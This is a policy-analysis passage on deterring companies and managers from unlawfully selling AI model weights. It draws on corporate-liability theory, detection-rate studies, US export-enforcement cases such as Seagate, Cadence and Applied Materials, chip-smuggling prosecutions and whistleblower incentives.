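A company weighs the same gain, detection probability and loss as an individual seller, but the people who decide may bear little of the loss. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could sell a model unlawfully for $100 million, with a 20% chance of a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $200 million, so the sale would cost shareholders $100 million on average. The chief executive owns 3% of the shares and would get a $5 million bonus for the deal. He would gain $8 million and his share of the expected fine would be $6 million, so he has a reason to go ahead. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) likewise suggests that managers with small shareholdings may commit fraud even when it costs the company more than it brings in.

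The founders of a small start-up often own much of it, so a fine hurts them more. But a start-up that is running out of money may be judgment-proof. If it has $5 million left and sells its model for $50 million, a court can take at most $55 million, however large the fine. The sale then pays unless the chance of detection is above 91%. If the company has spent the money by the time anyone investigates, even certain detection may not deter it.

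A corporate sale can also look like ordinary business. Companies license models, contribute technology to joint ventures and buy each other, and any of these deals can lawfully transfer weights to someone else. A corporate sale leaves more evidence of the transfer than a theft does, in contracts and accounts, but weaker evidence of intent. A manager can say he thought the licence was lawful, which may be enough to defeat a charge of wilfully breaking export law.

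### Why a company may prefer not to look

US law generally holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work if they mean to benefit the company. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) notes that this applies even to junior staff who disobey explicit orders. A developer is not liable under this rule for an engineer who steals its weights to sell for himself. It could be liable for a sales manager who ships weights to a forbidden customer to meet a target, and a rival developer could be liable for a team leader who uses a recruit's stolen files.

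The law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that such strict liability can discourage companies from supervising their staff. Monitoring deters some offences, but it also exposes others for which the company then has to pay. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that an employee makes an illegal sale, a 10% chance that the authorities find out, and a fine of $100 million. The company expects to pay $400,000 a year. If monitoring halves the chance of an offence to 2% but raises the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine rises to $1 million. The company is $600,000 a year worse off for preventing half the offences, even before it pays for the monitoring, and doubling the fine would double that loss.

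Arlen and Kraakman proposed a high penalty, reduced if the company has monitored its staff, reported what it found and cooperated with investigators. Such a company would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, to give it a reason to prevent offences in other ways and to avoid business that carries too much risk.

A discount for self-reporting has to be large to work. A company that discovers an offence can report it and pay the reduced fine, or hide it and risk the full one. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 20%, reporting is cheaper only if the reduced fine is less than a fifth of the full fine. For a serious offence, even the reduced fine could bankrupt the company, in which case the discount gives it no reason to report. A start-up that had sold a dangerous model could easily be in that position.

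A duty to report also makes a company's threats to its own staff more believable. If the company faces a heavy penalty for staying silent, it has a reason to call the police instead of settling the matter quietly.

The main drawback is that a court has to judge whether a company did enough. A compliance programme can look impressive on paper but find nothing, and NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues against exempting companies solely because they have one that seems effective. Very harsh penalties may also backfire. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that threatening a firm's survival can discourage monitoring within professional firms, such as accountancy partnerships. It is unclear whether this applies to AI start-ups partly owned by their engineers.

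Since 1991, American sentencing guidelines have offered reduced fines to companies that report their own crimes. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, calculates that the reductions are too small to make reporting worthwhile when it greatly raises the chance of punishment. The percentage reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, where the government most needs help. Crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before, which suggests that the reductions did little to speed up detection.

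### What US authorities offer companies that confess

Prosecutors have since moved towards not charging such companies. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits and compensate victims. A company that cooperates and reforms but doesn't qualify will usually get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the fine range. By the reasoning above, a 75% reduction makes confession worthwhile only if the company thinks discovery is more than 25% likely.

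The change matters most for export and national-security offences, which the department's National Security Division handles. The division's own 2024 policy normally promised a non-prosecution agreement, rather than a decision not to prosecute, to a company that confessed. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, count only four public resolutions in the decade that the division had such policies. In two of them, the organisation was largely a victim of its own employees. The three lawyers doubt that the division will be as lenient as the new text suggests, because the seriousness of the offence is one of the "aggravating circumstances" and the division has long considered export crimes unusually serious.

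The first test was fairly encouraging for companies. Between 2020 and 2024, two subsidiaries of the German engineering company Bosch sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US licences. Bosch reported the sales before finishing its own investigation, and added 66 people to its compliance staff. In June 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, on condition that Bosch give up its pre-tax profit of $11.4 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million for 109 alleged violations, after a 50% reduction for disclosure and cooperation, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

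Bosch could count $7.8 million of its payment to BIS towards the profit it owed, so it paid about $40 million in total, three and a half times what it had earned. Without the discount, the penalty and the profit together would have come to about $83 million. If a company risked only these payments, keeping quiet would be cheaper on average unless it thought the chance of discovery was at least 47%. The risk of a criminal fine and lost business lowers that threshold, possibly by a lot.

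Under a September 2024 rule, BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, NYU's compliance blog reports. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that BIS fined the company Exyte even though it had disclosed its violations, and warns that more such fines could lead companies to settle these matters internally. A company that discloses only to BIS or the Treasury, and not to the Justice Department's National Security Division, gets no credit in a criminal case, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. The division also wants companies to disclose breaches of foreign-investment law (Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) lists the offences), which could matter if a sale of weights took the form of an acquisition.

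Bosch sold sensors and said it had misunderstood a complicated rule. A developer that sold a frontier model to a foreign army could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules, and prosecutors might well find the offence too serious for a declination. The policy is therefore most uncertain for the most harmful sales. It should work better for a company that discovers that a subsidiary or salesman has sent weights to the wrong customer, because an early report might let the government act before the buyer uses the model.

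### Fines, inspections and combined measures

Research on whether penalties deter companies is much weaker than research on street crime, because nobody keeps a reliable count of corporate offences and studies use many different measures. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) covers 265 eligible studies and pools the results of those with usable data. The table gives the average results for offending by companies, from studies that compared companies at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. A group difference is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread among companies.

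| Measure | Type of result | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
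| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment had no clear effect. Regulatory policy had a large effect in one set of studies and none in the other, so the large effect is hard to trust. Combined measures did better, but their correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Older studies and those with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller.

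*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by much the same team, used 80 results from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The paper recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by other kinds of intervention. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) uses the same data to warn against pooling studies of an offence that researchers define so loosely. An average of results on pollution, price-fixing and unsafe factories may not describe any of them well.

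This evidence may apply even less well to the sale of weights. An inspector can test a factory's waste water, but no inspection of an AI company can prove that it has not given someone a copy of its weights. Inspectors could still check its licences, payments and list of authorised copies, which would make a disguised sale riskier. Fines may also still deter companies, despite the weak results for punishment. Most companies in these studies probably faced modest fines and a low risk of detection, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of a large fine that a company expects to pay.

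### How many corporate offences stay hidden

A researcher can estimate the share of undetected crimes if something suddenly exposes nearly all the crimes in one group. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors. Journalists and investors searched the clients' accounts for other scandals.

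The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before then, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. If fraud comes to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, and both groups were equally dishonest, then normal scrutiny finds at most a third of it. The researchers' actual best estimate of the detection rate is similar, at 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%, although broader definitions of fraud gave figures of around 50%. The true rate is probably lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research on auditing supports.

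Economists have used other methods for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied how long cartels had lasted before American authorities caught them. If the risk of discovery is the same every year, an average life of six or seven years implies a risk of about 15% a year. Bryant and Eckard's estimate of 13% to 17% is an upper limit, because the data omit undiscovered cartels.

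Peter Ormosi (2014) used a method from ecology to estimate that fewer than a fifth of companies in cartels are discovered. If a biologist tags 50 fish and a second netting brings up 10 of them, the net probably catches about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Ormosi applied the same reasoning to companies that the European Commission had caught more than once. His estimate would be wrong if companies with a record were easier or harder to catch than others, and they may well be.

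None of these rates applies directly to weights. Public companies publish accounts that auditors and investors study, and a cartel must keep coordinating for years while its customers pay higher prices. A sale of weights can be over in a day, and its victims may not notice. One company's secret sale is therefore probably harder to discover than the average accounting fraud, unless the buyer also needs updates and technical help. A regulator could get a better estimate by thoroughly auditing a random sample of companies that hold licensed weights and comparing the violations it found with those discovered elsewhere.

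Cartels also provide the best evidence that leniency works. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. Leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its old level, which is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. He estimated from his model that the change raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%.

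Only the first cartel member to confess gets full immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first. A sale of weights to a foreign government creates much less of this fear, because the seller knows the buyer has little to gain from American immunity. Leniency should work better where the deal also needs an American broker, lender or cloud provider, any of whom might go to the authorities first.

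### The theft from Micron

The best-documented case of companies accused of receiving stolen chip technology began when United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. UMC made one of them, Chen Zhengkun, a senior vice president. He led negotiations with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company for which UMC was to develop memory technology. UMC had not made memory chips before.

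Two of the recruits brought confidential Micron files with them. UMC later admitted, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, that its IT department had found Micron's material on one recruit's computer. Chen then approved equipment that let the team keep using the material where the department could not see it. UMC's monitoring had worked, but Chen, who had the power to act on what it found, was running the project. He later became president of Fujian Jinhua.

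In September 2018 a US grand jury indicted both companies and the three men for conspiring to steal Micron's secrets to benefit a Chinese state-owned company. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft. It paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Fujian Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the other charges against it.

UMC's fine was the second-largest ever in an American criminal trade-secret case, but it was only 0.7% of the $8.75 billion that the Justice Department, when it announced the charges, said the secrets could be worth at most. The department also said then that the companies could face fines of more than $20 billion. UMC's fine was 15% of the roughly $400 million that Fujian Jinhua had promised it for developing the technology, although UMC probably never received all of that money because the project stopped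 after the indictment. A company that expected to keep such a fee could have made a profit even if it was certain to be fined.

In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the alleged beneficiary. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Prosecutors had dropped the heavier charges against UMC in return for its cooperation, but that cooperation was not enough to convict Fujian Jinhua. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges* reports that the three men never appeared in an American court.

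Fujian Jinhua nevertheless suffered a severe penalty before any trial. In 2018 the US government barred it from buying American components, software and technology (GDN Online, *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*), and its plans for mass production stalled. Officials could impose the ban without proving a crime to a judge. The ban was much faster than the prosecution and probably cost the company more than a fine like UMC's would have. But a court later acquitted the company, which is a serious objection to using such bans as punishment.

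The affair is only a mild warning to a company tempted to buy stolen weights. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew where the model came from. A ban on buying advanced chips could hurt an AI company more than a fine would, unless the company is already banned from buying them.

### Fines on companies or prison for managers

Personal liability can deter a manager when a corporate fine does not. The chief executive in the earlier example expects to make $2 million from an unlawful sale. Suppose that discovery would also end a career worth $8 million to him and send him to prison for two years, and that he values avoiding each year in prison at $2 million. At a 20% detection probability, his expected loss is $2.4 million, which exceeds his gain from the sale. A fine on the company alone would have to exceed $1.3 billion to deter him, which is more than the company could pay.

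In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) thinks that managers are prime targets for such incentives because of their power over employees, and that civil liability and pay arrangements influence managers only to a limited extent. But prosecutors often struggle to prove what a senior manager knew, especially if several departments handled the deal. Managers who fear prison may also avoid learning about problems, much as companies under strict liability may avoid looking for them.

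Corporate fines are still necessary. They give shareholders a reason to pay for monitoring, and a large company can pay more than any manager could. NYU's article argues that governments must reliably detect and punish both companies and individuals. For model weights, there is a stronger case for threatening managers who approve a sale with a real prospect of prison, because the harm could easily exceed what the company owns.

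Punishing managers makes it harder to persuade companies to confess. The Justice Department expects a company that seeks leniency to hand over the relevant facts, and its letter to Bosch does not protect any individuals. A chief executive who arranged a sale would incriminate himself by having the company confess, so the offer of leniency has to appeal to someone else with authority, such as the board.

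A company's new owner may also report an illegal sale. The private equity firm White Deer reported illegal exports by Unicat, a company it had recently acquired. According to Fagell and colleagues, prosecutors declined in 2025 to charge White Deer and gave Unicat a non-prosecution agreement. Large companies often buy AI start-ups, and a buyer that finds an old, unlicensed transfer of weights in a start-up's records has good reason to report it, since the buyer's own managers had no part in the transfer.

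## What export-control enforcement shows

Since 2023 the US government has penalised several large technology companies for selling to Chinese customers without a licence. Each company had to weigh profit against a penalty, and the same law would apply to a developer selling its own model weights if export controls covered them. These cases are therefore a better guide to how such a developer might behave than cases of price-fixing or accounting fraud. They are much less useful for estimating the developer's chance of getting caught, because chips and weights reach buyers in very different ways.

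### How BIS builds a case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement. Some companies report their own violations, and the public can use a hotline and an online form, which BIS advertises in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). BIS can also send officers to check that goods are where the exporter said they would be, but it has few of them. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) counted one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

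Besides "is informed" letters, BIS sends companies "red flag" letters warning that a particular customer may be passing goods on to someone else. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the company must then check the customer more carefully, and that ignoring the warning can increase a later penalty. The letter also makes it much harder for the company to claim that it didn't know.

Investigators can subpoena a company's records, and they often work with the FBI or Homeland Security. If BIS finds a violation, it sends the company a proposed charging letter, and large companies usually settle. The Justice Department can prosecute if it thinks the violation was wilful.

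For any large sale, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. BIS's guidelines, revised in 2024, set the starting point for a penalty at up to that maximum in the worst cases and up to the value of the transaction in lesser ones. These limits are halved for a company that reported itself. Officials then adjust the figure for factors such as the company's cooperation and the harm to national security.

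A company that faces the maximum penalty of twice the value of a sale, but would keep its profit, breaks even when its chance of paying the penalty is half its profit margin. If it earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales, that chance is 10%. Copying model weights costs almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is profit and this chance rises to about 50%. If the government also takes back the price, the break-even chance falls to about 33%.

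The formula also bases the penalty on the price of a sale rather than the harm. A developer might give a foreign partner its weights in exchange for computing power or market access, leaving no contract price to double. Prosecutors faced a similar problem in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, because the design-software company had lent some of its equipment to the customer. They counted the loans at market value. Frontier weights have no market price, so a developer and the government could easily disagree about their value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

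### Seagate

In August 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on the Chinese technology company Huawei to some goods made abroad with American technology. Two of the world's three makers of hard disk drives said they had stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, said in September that it would continue, and over the next year or so it supplied Huawei with 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, according to the bureau's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

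BIS described the $300 million penalty as more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the drives, which puts the estimate below $150 million. If the profit was close to that, the sales would still have been profitable on average unless the chance of paying such a penalty exceeded about 50%. With the maximum penalty BIS could have sought, $2.2 billion, that threshold would have been about 7%.

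Seagate is also paying its $300 million penalty in instalments of $15 million a quarter over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the penalty was worth about $230 million on the day of the settlement.

Seagate had been public about its sales to Huawei, so it was probably relying on its reading of the rule rather than on secrecy. The case is therefore weak evidence about detection, but it shows how one company can profit when its competitors comply. Huawei had no other supplier of drives, and it signed a three-year agreement with Seagate. Similarly, if most AI developers refuse to sell weights to a particular government, the last one willing to sell can charge more.

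### Cadence

In February 2015, the US government added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons research. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center, until September 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* values these exports at $45.3 million.

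On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would need a licence, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to avoid using the university's name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". Sales staff earned commissions for meeting their quotas. Technicians installed equipment on the campus, which one of them described as a military base.

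Cadence's American lawyers noticed the connection only in 2020, when a change in the export rules led them to check customers more closely. They stopped the sales. But Cadence then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, a related Chinese company, and didn't report the violations to prosecutors. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues write in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* that the company began an internal investigation after BIS subpoenaed it.

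In July 2025, nearly ten years after the first unlawful export, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay a net $140.6 million to the two agencies. The account executive who had handled the university kept the job until September 2024.

The smallest part of the case is the most relevant to model weights. Three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, could still download Cadence's software after they were listed because of gaps in Cadence's systems. BIS counted these downloads as violations, although the companies never received the licence keys they needed to run most of the software. Ordinary weight files need no such key, so a developer that forgot to close one customer's download account could lose a working model without anyone intending to sell it.

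### Applied Materials

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, received an "is informed" letter on 25 September 2020 that required it to get a licence to send certain machines to SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. The company applied for licences, but it also sped up a plan to ship partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finish them there and send them on to SMIC. A manager told staff the day after the letter to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

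Applied Materials' trade specialists thought that finishing the machines in Korea made them foreign goods, outside the export control. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. In February 2026 BIS imposed a $252.5 million penalty for 56 violations, exactly twice the value of the machines and the most the law allows. Prosecutors and the securities regulator closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

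Lawyers disagree about whether Applied deliberately evaded the rules. Arnold & Porter reads the findings as evidence of active evasion, while ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never accused the company of trying to evade them. The bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* supports ArentFox Schiff, since it repeatedly attributes the violations to a misunderstanding. So a company can face the maximum civil penalty for a mistake, at least if the mistake worked in its favour. That should worry an AI developer relying on a clever legal argument that a transfer of weights needs no licence.

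But the penalty was only about 1% of Applied's 2022 revenue, and it was small compared with what the company thought was at stake. Applied feared losing $112 million to $150 million a year in sales of these machines, and over $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. A company may break the law on one sale to keep a customer for many others, and a penalty formula based on the value of that one sale doesn't account for this.

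BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, so the ban could have ruined it. ArentFox Schiff notes that the suspension depends on paying the penalty and completing two audits, not on avoiding further violations. Ruining a leading American chip-equipment company would also hurt the United States, so Applied had reason to doubt that BIS would ever enforce such a ban. A leading AI developer could have the same doubt about a penalty that would ruin it.

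### The smuggling rings

AI chip smugglers run much smaller businesses than these, and they face prison. In a case the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia AI chips over about eight months. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million worth. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to the local news outlet Covering Katy.

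Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty to related charges. The Wire China reports that on the day the department announced the case, the government was already allowing exports of a chip model that accounted for many of the smuggled chips. Smugglers who expect the rules to loosen may worry less about a trial that is far off.

On 1 October 2026, the Department of Justice announced the arrest of a Californian computer dealer on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026)). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names him as Greg Lui and dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024. The charges have not been proved.

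A week later, a broker admitted his part in a scheme to send servers built by the American company Super Micro to China, while the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges against him (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial will start in March 2027. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

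### What the penalties amount to

The table adds Bosch, which reported its own unlawful sales to Huawei. Shares are penalties divided by the value of the exports.

| Case | Value of exports | Penalty or status | Share | First violation to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | 2 years 8 months |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 310% | 9 years 10 months |
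| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | 5 years 3 months |
| Bosch (2026) | Over $70 million | About $40 million | Under 60% | About 6 years |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, with attempts | Hsu pleaded guilty; two men deny charges | – | 1 year, to Hsu's plea |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million, alleged | Arrested; charges unproved | – | About 3 years, to arrest |
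| Super Micro servers | Not yet established | One guilty plea; co-founder denies charges | – | – |

Applied paid seven times as much per dollar of exports as Seagate, although neither was prosecuted. Officials may have become stricter, or they may have thought a $2.2 billion penalty was too large for Seagate. Either way, a company planning an unlawful sale can't closely predict its penalty from past cases.

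The delays also make the penalties a weaker deterrent. At a discount rate of 10%, Applied's penalty was worth about $153 million at the time of its first violation, and Cadence's about $55 million. The managers who approve a sale may discount a future penalty more heavily, because they can expect to have left the company by the time it is imposed. The employees responsible for Applied's shipments no longer work there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

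BIS has not said how it learned of Applied's shipments. In the other company cases, insiders knew of the sales first. Bosch reported its own sales, Seagate announced its plans to sell, and Cadence's lawyers found its sales but did not report them. An anonymous tip, perhaps also from an insider, led Singapore's police to three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. An outside research company, TechInsights, exposed the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC's sales to Huawei. It took apart a Huawei chip and found that it seemed to come from TSMC, which had made millions of them for front companies. TSMC reported this to the US authorities only after TechInsights had contacted it.

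### How likely a smuggler is to get caught

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have sent to China. Grunewald cites a Chinese founder's estimate that the country had more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, although it was never legal to sell them there. In a separate paper, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The research group IAPS, where Grunewald works, favours paying informants and so has a reason to stress how much BIS misses, but the range also includes much less alarming figures.

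The median estimate of smuggled chips comes to $3.2 billion at about $23,000 a chip, the average price in three cases that journalists reported in 2024. The Lui and Singapore cases date from roughly the same period and together involve about $690 million if the allegations are right, or about a fifth of that total. Their share would be less than a tenth if smugglers moved 400,000 chips. If smugglers moved only 10,000, the two cases would exceed the estimated value of all the chips smuggled.

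Even a reliable figure for 2024 would change, because investigators will keep finding old cases for years. It would also measure the share of goods rather than the share of smugglers. Large shipments are probably easier to notice, so a small dealer's risk is likely lower.

The average expected penalty is easier to estimate than the detection probability. Dividing a year's penalties by the value of its unlawful exports gives the expected penalty per dollar, even if the number of undetected offenders is unknown. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, civil and criminal penalties for export violations of every kind totaled $29 million in the median year since 2011. That is less than one cent per dollar of smuggled AI chips, using the median estimate of their value. In a year with a penalty as large as Applied's, the figure would be about eight cents. Offenders may also face prison,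 but these penalties alone would hardly discourage anyone with a decent profit margin.

Black-market prices may also indicate how likely smugglers think they are to be caught. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. A smuggler who buys a server for $100 and sells it for $150 can lose one shipment in three and still break even, if he loses only the goods. If each seizure also brings a $200 fine, he can lose only one in seven. He has other costs and may go to prison, so a smuggler who stays in the business for money presumably thinks the risk is lower than that. He could be wrong, but to deter him, enforcement has to raise the risk he perceives.

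The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million in 2025, for licensing as well as enforcement, and Congress raised it by 23% for 2026. More agents should help, but BIS is also shifting some of the work to companies. Under its November 2026 rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers, and exporters generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule may be a response to suspicions about very large deals. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

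### Whether enforcement changes what exporters do

Few studies separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the rules. The economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that when Chinese companies came under export controls, their American suppliers tended to drop them, and often dropped other Chinese customers too. This is good evidence that established companies take the controls seriously. It doesn't show whether the suppliers feared a penalty, a scandal or simply breaking the law, or whether a larger penalty would have changed anything.

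In the individual cases, too, companies obeyed most of the time, but when a large customer was at stake they looked for a way to keep it that seemed legal or that head office would not notice. Two of the three drive makers stopped selling to Huawei at once. Applied Materials sought more than 100 licences to supply SMIC between 2020 and 2022, and Cadence's lawyers found the military university because a new rule made them look.

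A large AI developer would probably behave similarly. It might license the weights to a foreign joint venture without asking who controls it, rather than secretly sell them to a forbidden buyer. For such a company, a clear rule and an early warning letter may prevent more transfers than a larger penalty. Smugglers are different because they already know they are breaking the law.

### From chips to weights

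A smuggler of AI chips needs suppliers, warehouses, freight companies and false paperwork, which leaves investigators with more people to question. Prosecutors in the Gong case say that workers in several American warehouses relabelled the chips for him. Weights cross a border as data, so there is no customs form or shipment to inspect. The buyer of weights may also need no further help from the seller, whereas Cadence's customer needed engineers on its campus, and their emails and work orders later became evidence.

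Repetition makes an even larger difference, as it does with restaurant theft. If each unlawful export had an independent 1% chance of exposing the seller, the chance of exposure would have been 99% for Seagate's 429 violations and about 43% for Applied's 56, compared with 1% for a single sale of weights. These figures are rough, since one careless email can expose a whole series of violations.

Chips are also easier than model weights to identify after an illicit sale. TechInsights could buy a Huawei product and examine the chips inside. An outsider can sometimes recognise a stolen model from its answers, as users did with Mistral's, but only if the holder lets the public use it. An intelligence service could run a stolen model on its own machines without outsiders seeing its answers. Officials could count the chips in a data centre, but finding an authorised copy of a model would not rule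 out unauthorised copies elsewhere.

In some ways, though, weights are easier to protect than chips. Thousands of dealers can lawfully resell chips, so a smuggler's purchases look much like everyone else's, and Nvidia may not know where its chips end up once a distributor has them. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, and they rarely share them, so almost any large outgoing copy should need an explanation. The owner can also record each access to the files, but these records do little good if the owner is the seller.

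Illicit sales of chips and of model weights both leave a payment trail. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A buyer of weights might pay a similar sum, and would also need many advanced chips to serve the model widely. BIS's new checks on data centres could alert it to such a buyer, although they would show who was renting the chips rather than which model was running on them.

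A single secret sale of weights is probably harder to detect than a chip-smuggling business. A company that sells a model and then supplies updates and technical support runs a risk of detection closer to Cadence's. Even then, late detection is less useful for weights than for chips. Investigators who break up a smuggling ring can seize the next shipment, as they did in Operation Gatekeeper, where less than a third of the chips the ring sought reached China. But the first delivery of weights gives the buyer the whole model, and a penalty five years later would concern a model that had long been out of date.

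## Whether paying whistleblowers uncovers and deters violations

Employees at Cadence and Bosch knew that their companies were supplying restricted Chinese customers long before the US government found out. Whistleblower rewards pay people in that position if their information leads to a penalty, usually with a share of the money collected. Fairly good evidence shows that rewards bring in useful information about fraud. The evidence that they deter fraud is weaker, and mostly concerns offences that go on for years and that several employees can see.

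### How a reward changes the seller's risk

An offence is more likely to be detected when more of the people who know about it are willing to report it. Suppose the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering a sale of weights on their own, and three other people know about it, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The seller escapes only if the authorities miss the sale and all three stay silent, so the detection probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 42%. If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting to 30%, the detection probability rises to 73%. The illustrative employee with a $10 million offer and a one-year sentence breaks even at a detection probability of 50%, so this reward would make the sale unprofitable for him. If nobody else knows about the sale, the detection probability stays at 20% despite the reward.

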